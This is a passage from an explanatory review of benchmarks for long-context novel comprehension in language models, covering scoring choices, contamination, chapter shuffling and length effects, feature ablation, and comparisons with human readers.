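| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 47.6% | 64.8% | 13.9% |

The three best models with large windows did clearly better with the full text. GPT-4.1 mini could accept just as much text but gained almost nothing from it. Claude Opus 4's window held only 200,000 tokens, and Du and colleagues counted every question about a longer book as wrong, so its low score does not show that it read badly. On books that fitted each model's window, the full text beat repeated retrieval by 4.4 points on average.

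The advantage of full text also depends on how much text the retrieval system supplies. Three short passages are a much weaker alternative to full text than the 30 longer chunks that worked about as well in OAKS-N.

Questions based on encyclopedia pages also miss parts of a book. Wikipedia's plot summaries skip many chapters, so SagaScale probably has few questions about those chapters. Its filter for memorised answers will also become less effective, because it removed only questions that four models from 2025 could answer from memory.

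### Scores on newer models

Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) publicly ranks models on several tests with long inputs. Mai and Attia, who compiled it, took two tasks from *∞Bench*, one with multiple-choice questions about novels and one with summaries. They used 100 items for each and left out inputs longer than 128,000 words. GPT-4.1 answered 97 of the 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 99%, so this task can hardly distinguish between stronger models.

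Three of the models in the ranking also took part in TLDM, where their scores for characters' locations were very low.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions about novels | TLDM storyworld score, 64,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87% | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85% | 0.07 |

The order is the same in both columns. The high scores in the first probably overstate how well the models understand novels, because the multiple-choice questions are easier and concern books that the models may know. The very low scores in the second probably understate it, because the TLDM scoring rule penalises different wordings and missing minor characters.

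*∞Bench* changes the characters' names to prevent this, but a model can easily recognise *Jurassic Park* in one of the sample questions that Stanford CRFM prints. The question asks which species of dinosaur attacked "Ernie", and the text still mentions the company InGen. *One Thousand and One Pairs* found that GPT-4 Turbo could identify novels altered in this way and work out which names had changed.

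Llama 4 Scout scored highest on the summaries, with a ROUGE-L of 0.176. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order, and this score means little without a human score or a random baseline to compare it with.

All of these results predate the strongest models of late 2026, but *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) gives some evidence about models from this year. It introduces CrossChapterQA, a set of 1,853 questions about 14 old books, including *Little Women* and several by Arthur Conan Doyle. Each question depends on how two or more distant parts of a book relate, and most need three. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions as it worked through each book. It also wrote one set of reference answers, and GPT-5.7 Sol independently wrote another.

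The researchers compared the two sets of answers and found Claude's better for 578 questions, GPT's better for 561, and 714 ties. Both sets averaged 91.4 points. This suggests that current models can connect distant parts of a novel well once the relevant parts have been identified. Claude had the evidence in view when it answered, and GPT was told which sections each question required. Most of these books were probably also in both models' training data. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of a model that has to find the evidence itself in an unfamiliar novel.

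### Hints in the question

Models can often beat chance without the book. *Beyond Linear Context* (Fu, 2026; not the Fu who compared summaries written from memory and from full texts) tested this on 234 four-option questions from DetectiveQA. A small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, answered 40.2% correctly from the question and options alone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It may have remembered some of the novels, but some wrong options were probably also implausible to anyone who knows how detective stories work. With evidence from the book, its best score was 53.9%.

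A tester can express the benefit of the book as a share of the possible improvement:

gain from the book = (score with the book − score without it) / (1 − score without it)

For Fu's model this is (0.539 − 0.402) / (1 − 0.402), or about 23%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SagaScale it is at least 77%, since no model scored above 11.7% without the book. The comparison shows that a score of 54% can reflect much less reading than it seems to. It doesn't measure the models' relative abilities, since Fu's model is far smaller than Gemini and never received a full novel.

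The order of the options can also affect the model's accuracy. When Fu gave the model the paragraphs containing the official clues, with the options listed first, it answered 79% of the questions correctly if the right option was D and between 22% and 53% if it was A, B or C. Shuffling the options and asking each question several times would keep a preference for one letter from affecting the result.

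True-or-false claims also give the model details to search for. The claim about the reagents key names two characters, an object and the place it came from. In an open report, the model has to select the key without a prompt, so it could do well on claims and still leave the key out of its summary. Questions also cannot reveal the false events that a model would invent in its own account.

The other main limitation is that most of these tests cover little of each book. NoCha has about 15 pairs per book, or one for every 6,600 words. SagaScale has 11 questions per novel, and PRELUDE covers only one to four characters in each book. Epoch AI describes Fiction.liveBench as having 36 questions about 30 stories, so each question is worth almost three percentage points of the score. TLDM's location task, by contrast, covers every character in a book.

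The two formats can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A tester could look for characters whom a model places differently in its chapter-built and full-text lists. For each one, a reader who knows the book finds out which location is right and writes a pair of claims about it, which every model then judges. The reader checks only the points where the lists differ, which takes much less work than annotating the whole novel. This method will miss any mistake that appears in both lists, so the reader should also write some pairs about points on which the lists agree.

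## Varying length, chapter order and the part asked about

When a model lists a wrong location, testers cannot tell from the error alone what caused it. The model may have missed a chapter, confused the order of two chapters, or handled the text badly because it was so long. Testers try to separate these causes by changing one thing about the input and seeing whether the score changes.

Hamilton and colleagues gave the TLDM models eight versions of each text, in addition to the title-only condition. One was the unaltered book. In three others, they sent each chapter as a separate message, cut everything after the window of interest, or put the chapters in random order. The remaining four combined these changes. They tested every version with all four windows, so for a forty-chapter novel the questions covered chapters 1 to 10, 1 to 20, 1 to 30 and 1 to 40.

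| Change | What a higher score would suggest | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| One chapter per message | The model had trouble telling where chapters begin and end | The message format causes problems of its own |
| Text cut to the window | Later chapters were interfering, through their length or their content | The model had been using later chapters to make sense of earlier ones |
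| Chapters shuffled | Probably chance | The model relies on the chapters being in order, or has trouble finding the ones it needs |

When the window is the whole book, nothing is cut off, so the "cut" and "unaltered" versions are the same text. Any difference between their scores shows how much a model's answers vary from one run to the next.

### Cutting off the rest of the book

Cutting the text raised scores for windows shorter than the whole book, and raised them most for the shortest windows in the longest books. The same pattern held when the researchers shuffled the remaining chapters or sent them separately.

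The pattern partly reflects how much text the cut removes. A 25% window removes 120,000 tokens from a 160,000-token novel but only 15,000 from a 20,000-token story, while a 75% window removes 40,000 tokens from the novel.

Length may not be the only reason the cut helps. Suppose a model has to report where everyone is at the end of chapter one of the invented novel about Clara, when Tom is in Leeds. A model that has all three chapters might answer "Halifax", because he ends up there. It has followed the story but failed to stop at the right point, which can happen even in a very short book. A tester can look for such mistakes by checking whether the wrong answers would be right for a later chapter.

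In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025; not the group behind *SagaScale*) found separate evidence that length alone can hurt performance. They inserted filler between the facts and the question in short problems. When the filler brought the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%, so finding the facts was not the main difficulty.

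The researchers also used blank spaces as filler, which contain nothing to confuse a model. The effect varied widely across three commercial models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, while Gemini gained about 6. Claude 3.5 lost almost 68 points on multiple-choice questions. These are older models and the problems were not stories, so the results show that length alone can affect performance, but not how much it does in a novel.

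DeepSeek V3 may also account for much of the benefit in TLDM's longest books. Its context window was probably too small for some of them, but a text cut to 25% of its length would usually fit. If the cut raised DeepSeek V3's summary score from 0.30 to 0.75 (0.75 is an invented figure), the average for the four models tested on these books would rise by 0.11 even if the other three did not improve.

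### Asking about more of the book

The difference in scores between the shortest and longest books grew with the window. For storyworlds, the scale on the chart of average scores reaches 0.4 when the question covers the first quarter of the book, but only about 0.15 when it covers the whole book.

A longer window gives the model more to follow and more to write. A summary with one sentence per chapter needs ten sentences for the first quarter of a forty-chapter novel and forty for the whole book. The list of characters grows too. A tester could keep the amount of writing constant by asking about the same five characters at the end of each window.

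### One chapter per message

Sending the chapters separately had little consistent effect on the scores, so unclear chapter boundaries were probably not a major cause of the models' difficulties, at least in books chosen for their clear chapters.

GPT-4.1 can place events in the wrong chapter even when it receives each chapter as a separate message. When it summarized *Christmas at Thompson Hall* this way, it put Mrs. Brown's search of the hotel for mustard in chapter 2. The search appears in the summary it wrote from chapter 1 alone.

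An average close to zero could also hide two opposite effects, if clearer boundaries help but a long series of messages does harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote less reasoning before answering when a conversation had more earlier messages, and also when they were given a single long input. For one Qwen model, a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning by 18%, and much longer inputs shortened it by 50%. The study used mathematics problems and models that reason at length, so it only suggests what to look for in TLDM.

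### Shuffling the chapters

Shuffling lowered the scores for summaries and storyworlds when the window was short, but had no consistent effect on the time estimates. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that models benefit from reading a text in its normal order, and suggest that some models follow a story inflexibly.

But shuffling also makes the right chapters harder to find. In a shuffled forty-chapter book, the original first ten chapters could be anywhere, so the model has to pick them out before it can summarise them. When the window is the whole book, the model needs every chapter, so it has nothing to pick out. This would explain why shuffling did the most harm with short windows.

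The combined version supports this explanation. When the researchers cut a book to the window and then shuffled what was left, the scores were better than for the unaltered book. Any harm from shuffling was therefore smaller than the benefit of removing the other chapters. Comparing the cut text in order with the same text shuffled would show how much harm shuffling does.

The models may also have picked up the original order from the chapter headings. GPT-4.1's summary of the shuffled *Christmas at Thompson Hall* puts all five chapters in the right sequence and labels them "Chapter I" to "Chapter V". The prompt and GPT-4.1's summaries of the other versions use Arabic numerals. The Roman numerals probably came from headings left in the text, in which case GPT-4.1 only had to sort the headings.

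GPT-4.1 might have managed without those clues, because Mrs. Brown has to put the plaster on Mr. Jones before she can apologise for it, and the model may also have known the story from training. One five-chapter example cannot show which clue it used.

*No More Free Lunch* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model receives 50 consecutive segments of a book in random order, without chapter headings, and has to restore the original order. Its example uses *Flatland*, and the score is Kendall's tau, which Hicke and colleagues also used to measure linearity. Running this test with and without headings would show how much the headings help.

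Other clues to the order would remain, probably including which characters appear together. *GraphLit* (2026) describes a small program that represents a novel as a changing network of characters linked to parts of the text. On about 1,700 novels it had not seen in training, the program put blocks of text into an order that correlated well with the original, and it beat earlier programs for ordering chapters.

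Tests also differ in which order they count as correct. In their shuffled version of *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, Pink and colleagues removed chapter numbers and dates and counted the shuffled order as correct, whereas TLDM's reference answers follow the original order. A model that relies on a passage's position in the input would do well on Pink and colleagues' test but could do badly on TLDM's, for example by reporting a character's location from whichever chapter came last.

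The scoring rules limit what TLDM can detect here. Two summaries with the same sentences in a different order are likely to have similar embeddings, so a model could get the whole sequence wrong and lose few points. For narrative time, the reference is the sum of the values for each chapter, which doesn't depend on their order. The steady time scores are therefore not evidence that the models worked out when things happened, especially as the scores were equally steady when the models weren't given the book.

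### What the comparison between lengths can show

Each TLDM length group contains a different set of ten books, so a lower score for the longest group could come from the kind of book or the quality of the reference answers as well as from length. Comparing windows avoids part of this problem because the windows are different parts of the same book.

The preprint's text and captions include no confidence intervals or significance tests, and with ten texts per group, the uncertainty could be large. If the scores of individual texts had a standard deviation of 0.15 (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.11 either side of a group's average. Many differences between neighbouring groups are smaller than that.

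The set of models also changes from group to group, since only four of the seven were tested on the longest books. The average summary score for unaltered texts falls from 0.76 on the shortest books to 0.65 on the longest. DeepSeek V3 accounts for the entire fall, since the other three models tested on the longest books average 0.76 on the shortest and 0.77 on the longest.

The 64,000-token figure is the boundary between two length groups, not a measured point at which performance starts to drop. A model that performed perfectly up to 90,000 tokens and then failed would also have a lower average for the group from 64,000 to 128,000.

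### Does ability grow with the size of the model?

Hamilton and colleagues write that long-context abilities "improve linearly with model size". Size here means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. If the relationship is linear, each additional billion parameters raises the score by the same amount.

Results from seven models cannot establish this. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed the sizes of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which leaves five models with known sizes. Three of those are close together, at 24, 27 and 32 billion parameters. The other two do not fit the pattern, because Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, summarised the longest novels far better than DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion. Both also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so "size" could mean either the total number of parameters or the number used per token.

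The models also differ in their training and context windows, so a fairer test would use several sizes from one family. Qwen 3, for example, ranges from under 1 billion to 235 billion parameters.

Qwen 3 32b also ran without its reasoning mode, which may matter more for long texts than for short ones. *CL-bench* (2026) tested how well models use new information in the text they receive. With inputs of up to 4,000 tokens, high and low reasoning effort often gave similar results. With longer inputs, more models gained substantially from high effort, although all of them still got worse as the text grew. Some of Qwen's steep decline in TLDM may therefore come from the missing reasoning.

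### Using the same book at several lengths

A better design is to ask about the same part of the same book each time and change only the text that follows it. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) applies this idea to short factual questions, adding irrelevant material while keeping the evidence for each answer in the text.

A tester could ask about the first 16,000 tokens of a novel and then add 0, 16,000, 48,000 or 112,000 more. The correct answer stays the same at every length. Changing the kind of text added would help identify the cause of any decline in accuracy.

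| Text added after the part asked about | What could lower the score |
|---|---|
| Blank space | Length |
| Chapters of an unrelated novel | Length and distraction |
| The rest of the same novel | Length, distraction and later events |

If scores fall only when the rest of the same novel is included, the model is probably mixing in later events. If blank space alone lowers scores, length is enough to cause the drop.

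The tester then compares each book with itself. Here are invented storyworld scores for five books.

| Book | No added text | 112,000 tokens added | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average drop is

mean drop ± t × s / √n

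where s is the standard deviation of the drops, n is the number of books, and t is about 2.78 for five books. This gives a drop of between 0.04 and 0.08. If the two columns came from different books, as in TLDM's length groups, the same scores would give an interval from a rise of 0.09 to a drop of 0.21. The tester could not even say whether length lowered the scores. Five books are enough in the invented case only because the drops are so similar. Real ones will probably vary more.

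The same design can also vary chapter order. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models predicted a fixed stretch of 30 tokens from the middle of a document, given up to 1,024 of the preceding tokens in either original or shuffled order. Comparing the two orders at each length separates the benefit of order from the benefit of having those tokens at all. With novels, the tester would remove the chapter headings, shuffle the chapters, and use several random orders, because some will be much easier to follow than others.

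### Removing parts of the model instead

Researchers can also change the model instead of the text. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the parts of three small models that respond to stories, and tested how the models behaved without those parts. Andrew Piper worked on both this study and NarraBench.

They used short passages from 18 genres, including fairy tales, legal texts and novels. Each had a score from 1 to 5 for "narrativity", the average of three ratings: how far it centres on someone who acts, how clearly events follow one another, and how vivid its world is. The researchers then took four steps:

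1. They recorded the activity of each model's attention heads, neurons and features. Features are patterns of activity that a separate program finds inside the model.
2. They selected the parts whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with narrativity.
3. They removed the contribution of those parts while the model was running.
4. They repeated the removal with the same number of parts chosen at random, ten times over.

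Removing the narrative features had the largest effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the 1,211 selected features, about 0.1% of the total, made the model worse at predicting the next word. The damage was greater for passages that were more like stories (a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 when features were removed at random).

The model also wrote less like a storyteller without the features most closely linked to characters who act. When it had to write a story about repairing a bicycle, it normally wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car. Without those features, it explained that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem.

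Liu and colleagues then tested two of the models on six benchmarks. The table shows the change in accuracy from removing narrative features, minus the change from removing random ones, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means removing narrative features lowered accuracy more.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma 2 2B, points | Llama 3.1 8B, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze (English) | Choose the ending of a four-sentence story | −9.1 ± 2.3 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
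| CosmosQA | Answer questions about events in personal blogs | −2.8 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Answer elementary science questions | +2.6 ± 2.5 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Prefer true answers to common misconceptions | +2.8 ± 2.2 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
| FaithDial | Prefer replies that keep to the supplied facts | −2.0 ± 1.2 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | Prefer replies that the evidence supports | +0.5 ± 1.6 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

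The results for the two story benchmarks are evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the model and its accuracy fell. The science questions make general damage a less likely explanation. The last three benchmarks, which concern false or unsupported statements, show no clear pattern. The effect also depends on language. In Gemma, it appeared in English, Russian, Chinese and Hindi, but in Llama it appeared only in English.

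It is less clear what the removed features do. Automatically generated descriptions of some of them mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences, so the set may partly respond to the style of stories instead of their content. The random features also did not match the narrative ones in how active they were, and removing a very active feature would probably do more damage. Random features with similar activity would be a better control.

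Features linked to one task could also affect another. In both models, removing the features linked to characters lowered the ratings for the sequence of events more than removing the features linked to events did.

The passages had a median length of 104 words, about a thousandth the length of a novel in TLDM's longest group, so the study cannot explain why a model loses track of a character over 100,000 words. Pink and colleagues ran a causal test on a whole novel, but it concerned the position of passages in the text. They removed the position signal in one attention head. In the smaller Llama model, they also strengthened the signal by a factor of 1.75, which raised accuracy by up to 9%.

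Researchers could combine the two approaches by removing the narrative features while a model answers questions about the first 16,000 tokens of a novel, and varying how much text follows those tokens. If removing the features harmed the answers more when more text followed, that would be evidence that the features help a model remember a story over long stretches of text.

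## Comparing model scores with human readers

On the longest TLDM novels, GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 for characters' locations. Nobody has given people the same task, so we don't know whether they would do better than this low score. A comparison with people also depends on what we expect someone who has followed a novel to know.

### Situation models

In a 1972 experiment, people heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and that a fish swam beneath them. Many later believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*, meaning the log. People rarely made this mistake when the turtles rested *beside* the log, even though the two versions again differed by only one pronoun. A fish that swims under turtles on a log also swims under the log, so in the first case both versions describe the same scene, and people seemed to remember that scene better than the words.

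Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, use this result to introduce the situation model, a reader's mental representation of what a text describes. Until the early 1980s, many psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a representation of the text itself. Two books from 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, changed this view.

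Zwaan (2015) writes in *Situation models, mental simulations, and abstract concepts in discourse comprehension* that Kintsch later worked out the idea in the most detail. In Kintsch's theory, a reader breaks a text into simple statements and links those that mention the same person or thing. The reader would link "The sailor gives Clara the letter" and "Clara burns the letter" twice, through Clara and through the letter.

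Sentences can share people and things without forming a story, though. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a passage about a Danish fishmonger called Anders, who is twice as old as his cousin in prison and whose wife has lost her bathing cap and double-parked her car. Each sentence connects to the one before, but together they don't describe any particular situation.

*The Construction of Situation Models in Narrative Comprehension* (1995) proposed that readers connect events along five dimensions: time, place, character, cause and goal. In Zwaan's account, readers compare each new event with the events already in mind. The more dimensions the events share, the more easily readers take in the new one and the more strongly they link it to the others in memory. Several experiments have supported both predictions.

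The table applies the five dimensions to the start of chapter two of the invented novel, where the story moves from the burning of the letter to the sailor's visit.

| Dimension | Does the new event connect with the last one? | Where TLDM tests this dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No, it happens twenty years earlier | Time task, but only the total duration |
| Place | No, it happens in Lisbon and not in Leeds | Storyworld task, but only the last location |
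| Character or object | Yes, both involve Clara and the letter | Storyworld task |
| Cause | Yes, Clara could not burn the letter without first receiving it | Summary task, if the summary mentions it |
| Goal | Unclear, because the book has not said why she burned it | Summary task, if the summary mentions it |

TLDM covers place and character directly and time in part. A good summary would also include causes and goals, but a summary can omit them and still get a high similarity score. A model could therefore do well on all three tasks without being able to explain why a character burned a letter. The backstories in PRELUDE and some claims in NoCha test causes and motives more directly.

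Two readers can correctly answer a question about a cause and still understand the event to different degrees. Zwaan describes a high jumper who injures his neck jumping over a bar. Someone who knows nothing about the sport can correctly answer that the jump caused the injury, while someone who has watched high jumping can also work out that he probably went over backwards and landed on his neck. A question that both answer correctly does not reveal this difference, and it would not reveal a similar difference between a person and a model.

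### What people remember of a long text

Stanhope, Cohen and Conway (1993), in *Very long-term retention of a novel*, tested 140 former students who had studied Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* at university between 3 and 39 months earlier. The students forgot many of the characters' names and roles within the first few months, names faster than roles, and then their memory for both levelled off. They remembered important events better than unimportant ones, and they were generally right about how far they could trust their answers. Students who got higher marks for an essay on the novel remembered it better.

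These results matter for the storyworld task because its scoring depends at least partly on matching names. A former student might remember where the mill owner in *Hard Times* ends up but not that he is called Bounderby. Scoring by name would count this as a miss. A test for people should therefore include a list of names with short descriptions, and models should get the same list.

People's knowledge of a text is far from complete even right after they read it. In *Comparing Comprehension of a Long Text Read in Print Book* (Mangen, Olivier and Velay, 2019), 50 young adults read a mystery story by Elizabeth George, half of them on paper and half on a Kindle. The story is 10,800 words long, much shorter than a novel, and took them 58 minutes on average to read. They then answered 64 multiple-choice questions from memory and put 14 shuffled events in order.

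| | Print | Kindle |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about characters | 76.4% | 72.2% |
| Questions about time | 57.1% | 44.0% |
| All questions | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of events in the wrong order, out of 91 | 4.8 | 7.8 |

Fourteen events make 91 pairs. Print readers put about 95% of these pairs in the right order, and Kindle readers about 91%. They did much worse on questions such as how long two characters stayed in a house. Apparently people can remember the order of events well without a good grasp of how long things took, at least in an easy story. This one had no significant flashbacks, so events happened in the order people read about them. Mangen and colleagues also tested only people who had read the story, so some of the 95% may reflect common sense about which events usually come first.

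Print readers may not always have an advantage. In *Experiencing literature on the e-reader* (Schwabe, Brandl and colleagues, 2021), 207 people read the first 20 pages of Arno Geiger's *Schöne Freunde*, an Austrian novel with many flashbacks and an unreliable narrator. Print and e-reader users did not differ significantly in how well they put ten events in order, either as the book tells them or as they happened in the story. The two groups also did about equally well at listing the people, animals and places they remembered.

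### Conditions for a fair comparison

The 57.1% for questions about time is not comparable to a TLDM time score of 0.57, because the two tests differ in almost every way.

| | Models in TLDM | Readers in the study by Mangen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Novels and parts of novels, some over 96,000 words | A story of 10,800 words |
| While answering | The text is available | The text is not available |
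| Knowledge of the questions | The prompt contains both the task and the text | Readers did not see the questions until they had finished |
| Earlier knowledge of the text | Possible, from training | None had read the story before |
| Reference answer | The model's own answers about chapters | Answers that the researchers judged correct |

When comparing model scores with human scores, it probably matters most whether each can consult the book while answering. A model with a novel in its context window is roughly like a person with the book on the desk, though the person has to remember where to look. The comparison favours the model if people answer from memory, and favours people if they have the book and the model receives only the title.

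Human scores also depend on time. At 186 words a minute, the speed of Mangen and colleagues' readers, a 96,000-word novel takes about 8.6 hours to read. Most people would spread this over several days and forget some of the beginning before they reached the end. With the book open and no time limit, a patient person could check every chapter and score close to 100% on many questions. That score would measure how well the questions work, but it would be misleading to treat it as an ordinary reader's score.

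People and models should also get the same instructions. Hicke and colleagues gave models Wikipedia's guidelines for writing plot summaries in half of their runs. This made the comparison with Wikipedia's own summaries fairer, because a model without the guidelines may write a different kind of summary even if it read the novel well. Wikipedia's summaries are still an unusual human baseline, since editors can consult the book and correct each other's work for years.

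Readers' background can matter more than their general reading ability. Zwaan and Radvansky describe a study in which children read about a soccer match. Third graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in the text, while seventh graders who knew little about it recalled 42%. Someone who has read fifty detective novels may have a similar advantage when reading another. Testers should therefore describe the readers, including what they usually read, rather than report their average score simply as "human performance".

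Finally, researchers need to score people's answers by the same rule as the models' answers. If a researcher accepts "the hotel" from a person as equivalent to "Paris" but a scoring program rejects the same answer from a model, the scores are not comparable.

### Why claim writers are not typical readers

According to the abstract of *One Thousand and One Pairs*, human readers find the NoCha task easy. But the people who wrote the claims chose both the books and the points to write about, and a writer is unlikely to pick a point she has forgotten or never understood. This choice more or less guarantees that she scores close to 100% on her own claims, even if she has forgotten other parts of the book.

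Suppose, for example, that two people each remember 60% of the points in a novel, but not the same ones. The first writes 15 pairs of claims about points she remembers, and would get all of them right. The second remembers 60% of those points and flips a coin for each claim about the rest. Since coin flips get both claims right a quarter of the time, his expected pair accuracy is

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70

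Both people know the book equally well, but one scores 100% and the other 70%.

The new readers' agreement with NoCha's labels is better evidence than the writers' own answers would be. Like the human results on PRELUDE, it shows what people can do when they know the book well. That is the right standard for checking the labels, but neither result measures how someone would score after reading the novel once, recently, for a study.

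### How disagreement between readers limits a score

Careful readers give different answers to some questions. In Underwood's data, two readers' estimates of how much time passes in a short passage had a correlation of 0.74, and GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's. The ratio of these correlations, 0.92, does not show that GPT-4 had 92% of human ability.

One problem is that 0.74 is not the highest score an estimator could get. To see why, treat each reader's estimate, on a log scale, as a shared value T plus an error of the reader's own:

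X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂

The standard assumptions are that the two errors are unrelated to each other and to T, and that they are equally large on average. The correlation between the readers is then the share of the variation in their estimates that comes from T:

corr(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = 0.74

A perfect estimator would give T itself. Its correlation with one reader would be the square root of that share:

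corr(T, X₁) = √0.74 ≈ 0.86

The result is higher than 0.74 because only one reader's errors are involved. When two people are compared, both make errors.

If GPT-4's errors are also unrelated to the readers' errors, dividing its correlation with a reader by 0.86 estimates its correlation with T.

| Estimator | Correlation with one reader | Estimated correlation with T |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect estimator | 0.86 | 1.00 |
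| Another reader | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.59 | 0.69 |

GPT-4's correlation in the last column is again 92% of the human reader's (0.79 against 0.86), but this is only a ratio of two correlations. Squaring them gives the share of variation that each set of estimates has in common with T, which is 74% for the reader and about 62% for GPT-4, leaving 26% and about 38% unexplained. A headline based on the same data could therefore say that GPT-4 is 92% as good as a person or that its unexplained variation is 44% greater, although neither figure measures ability.

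The sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 or the human readers did better. Dividing both ends of GPT-4's 95% confidence interval by 0.86 gives a range of roughly 0.66 to 0.90, which includes the human figure.

These assumptions may not hold exactly. If Underwood and the other readers adopted the same debatable convention while comparing their estimates, their errors are correlated, and T partly reflects that convention instead of the time that really passes. A perfect judge of time who did not share the convention could score below 0.86. One reader may also be more reliable than the other. If the first reader's correlation with T were 0.95, the second's would have to be about 0.78 to produce the same 0.74, and the highest possible score would depend on whose estimates the tester used. The calculation also assumes that the human estimate for each of GPT-4's 121 passages came from one person,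 and that people would have agreed equally well on those passages.

A tester can raise the limit by averaging several readers, because some of their errors cancel out. With k readers, it is

√(k × 0.74 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.74))

This gives 0.92 for two readers and 0.95 for three.

### Tracking objects in very short stories

Two studies from August 2026 gave people and models the same material. In the first, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Karolina Drożdż and Micha Heilbron tested whether people and models could track objects that someone moves while tidying a room.

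A computer program wrote the stories from templates. In the easiest, Dora puts a book in a basket. In a 54-word story at the fourth of five difficulty levels, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts the watch in the box.

Drożdż and Heilbron asked about an object's final location in two ways. In the open task, people and models had to name the place. In the other task, people chose between two answers. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of two continuations, such as Dora later taking a photo from the bag where she left it or from a drawer. Guessing on this second task would score 50%.

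The researchers recruited 48 native English speakers online and gave them up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people for the open task and 43 for the choice task. People did only the first four levels because a pilot had shown the fourth was already demanding.

| | Open task | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
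| People, levels 1 to 4 | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | not analysed | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | not analysed | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, before training to follow instructions | not analysed | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, after that training | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion, after that training | 65.6% | not given |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, after that training | 93.5% | not given |

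On the choice task, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched the people. Two larger models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, made almost no mistakes on either task. But the small models did less well on the open task, which is closer to what TLDM requires. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored about ten points lower than the people on that task.

The averages are not quite comparable, because the models' tests included the fifth level and had a larger share of hard stories, which probably lowered the models' average slightly. Leaving out people who scored below 50% also raised the human average, so neither choice can explain why the best models did better than people.

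The test conditions may partly explain the human scores. Even at the easiest level, where the stories were only a few sentences long, people got 13% of the open questions wrong. Some of these errors were probably lapses of attention over 46 similar trials. People also had to answer once the story was out of view, while the models still had the text in their context windows. With the story in view and no time limit, most adults would probably make very few mistakes.

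People's accuracy on the open task fell from 87.2% at the first level to 65.0% at the fourth. Drożdż and Heilbron attribute the drop to the number of things to track, not to the length of the story, because people did no worse with objects mentioned earlier. This is reasonable evidence for stories of about 50 words, but length could still matter over a week of reading.

To check whether models relied on knowing which objects usually go where, the researchers replaced ordinary objects with made-up words such as "kel" and with unlikely things such as a volcano or justice. Accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, so the models seem to have tracked where the objects were moved.

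If a model scores poorly on locations in a novel, the study makes it unlikely that the cause is an inability to replace an old location with a new one. It also shows that testers should not assume people would score 100%. But a novel of 96,000 words is nearly 1,800 times as long as Anna's story. Its characters have several names, it may only imply that someone has left the room, and it may go back twenty years in the next chapter. Drożdż and Heilbron do not claim that their results show human-level understanding of longer texts, and they cite earlier work in which larger models did worse than people at finding plot holes.

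### Which event felt longer?

In the second study, *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Catherine Bao and Vivek Srikumar tested five illusions of duration that psychologists had mostly studied with sounds and images. Each question presented two short passages about events that lasted equally long. People and models had to say which event felt longer, either to the character or to the reader.

| Illusion | Event that should feel longer to the character | Whose view produced the effect in people |
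|---|---|---|
| Emotional time dilation | Seeing a clown chase a child, not a flickering reflection | Character's |
| Oddball | Seeing the one unexpected photo in a slideshow | Character's and reader's |
| Familiarity | Assembling a bookshelf for the first time, not boiling water | Character's and reader's |
| Temporal order | Tying shoelaces in the wrong order and having to track each step | Reader's |
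| Filled duration | An empty evening, not a busy one | Character's |

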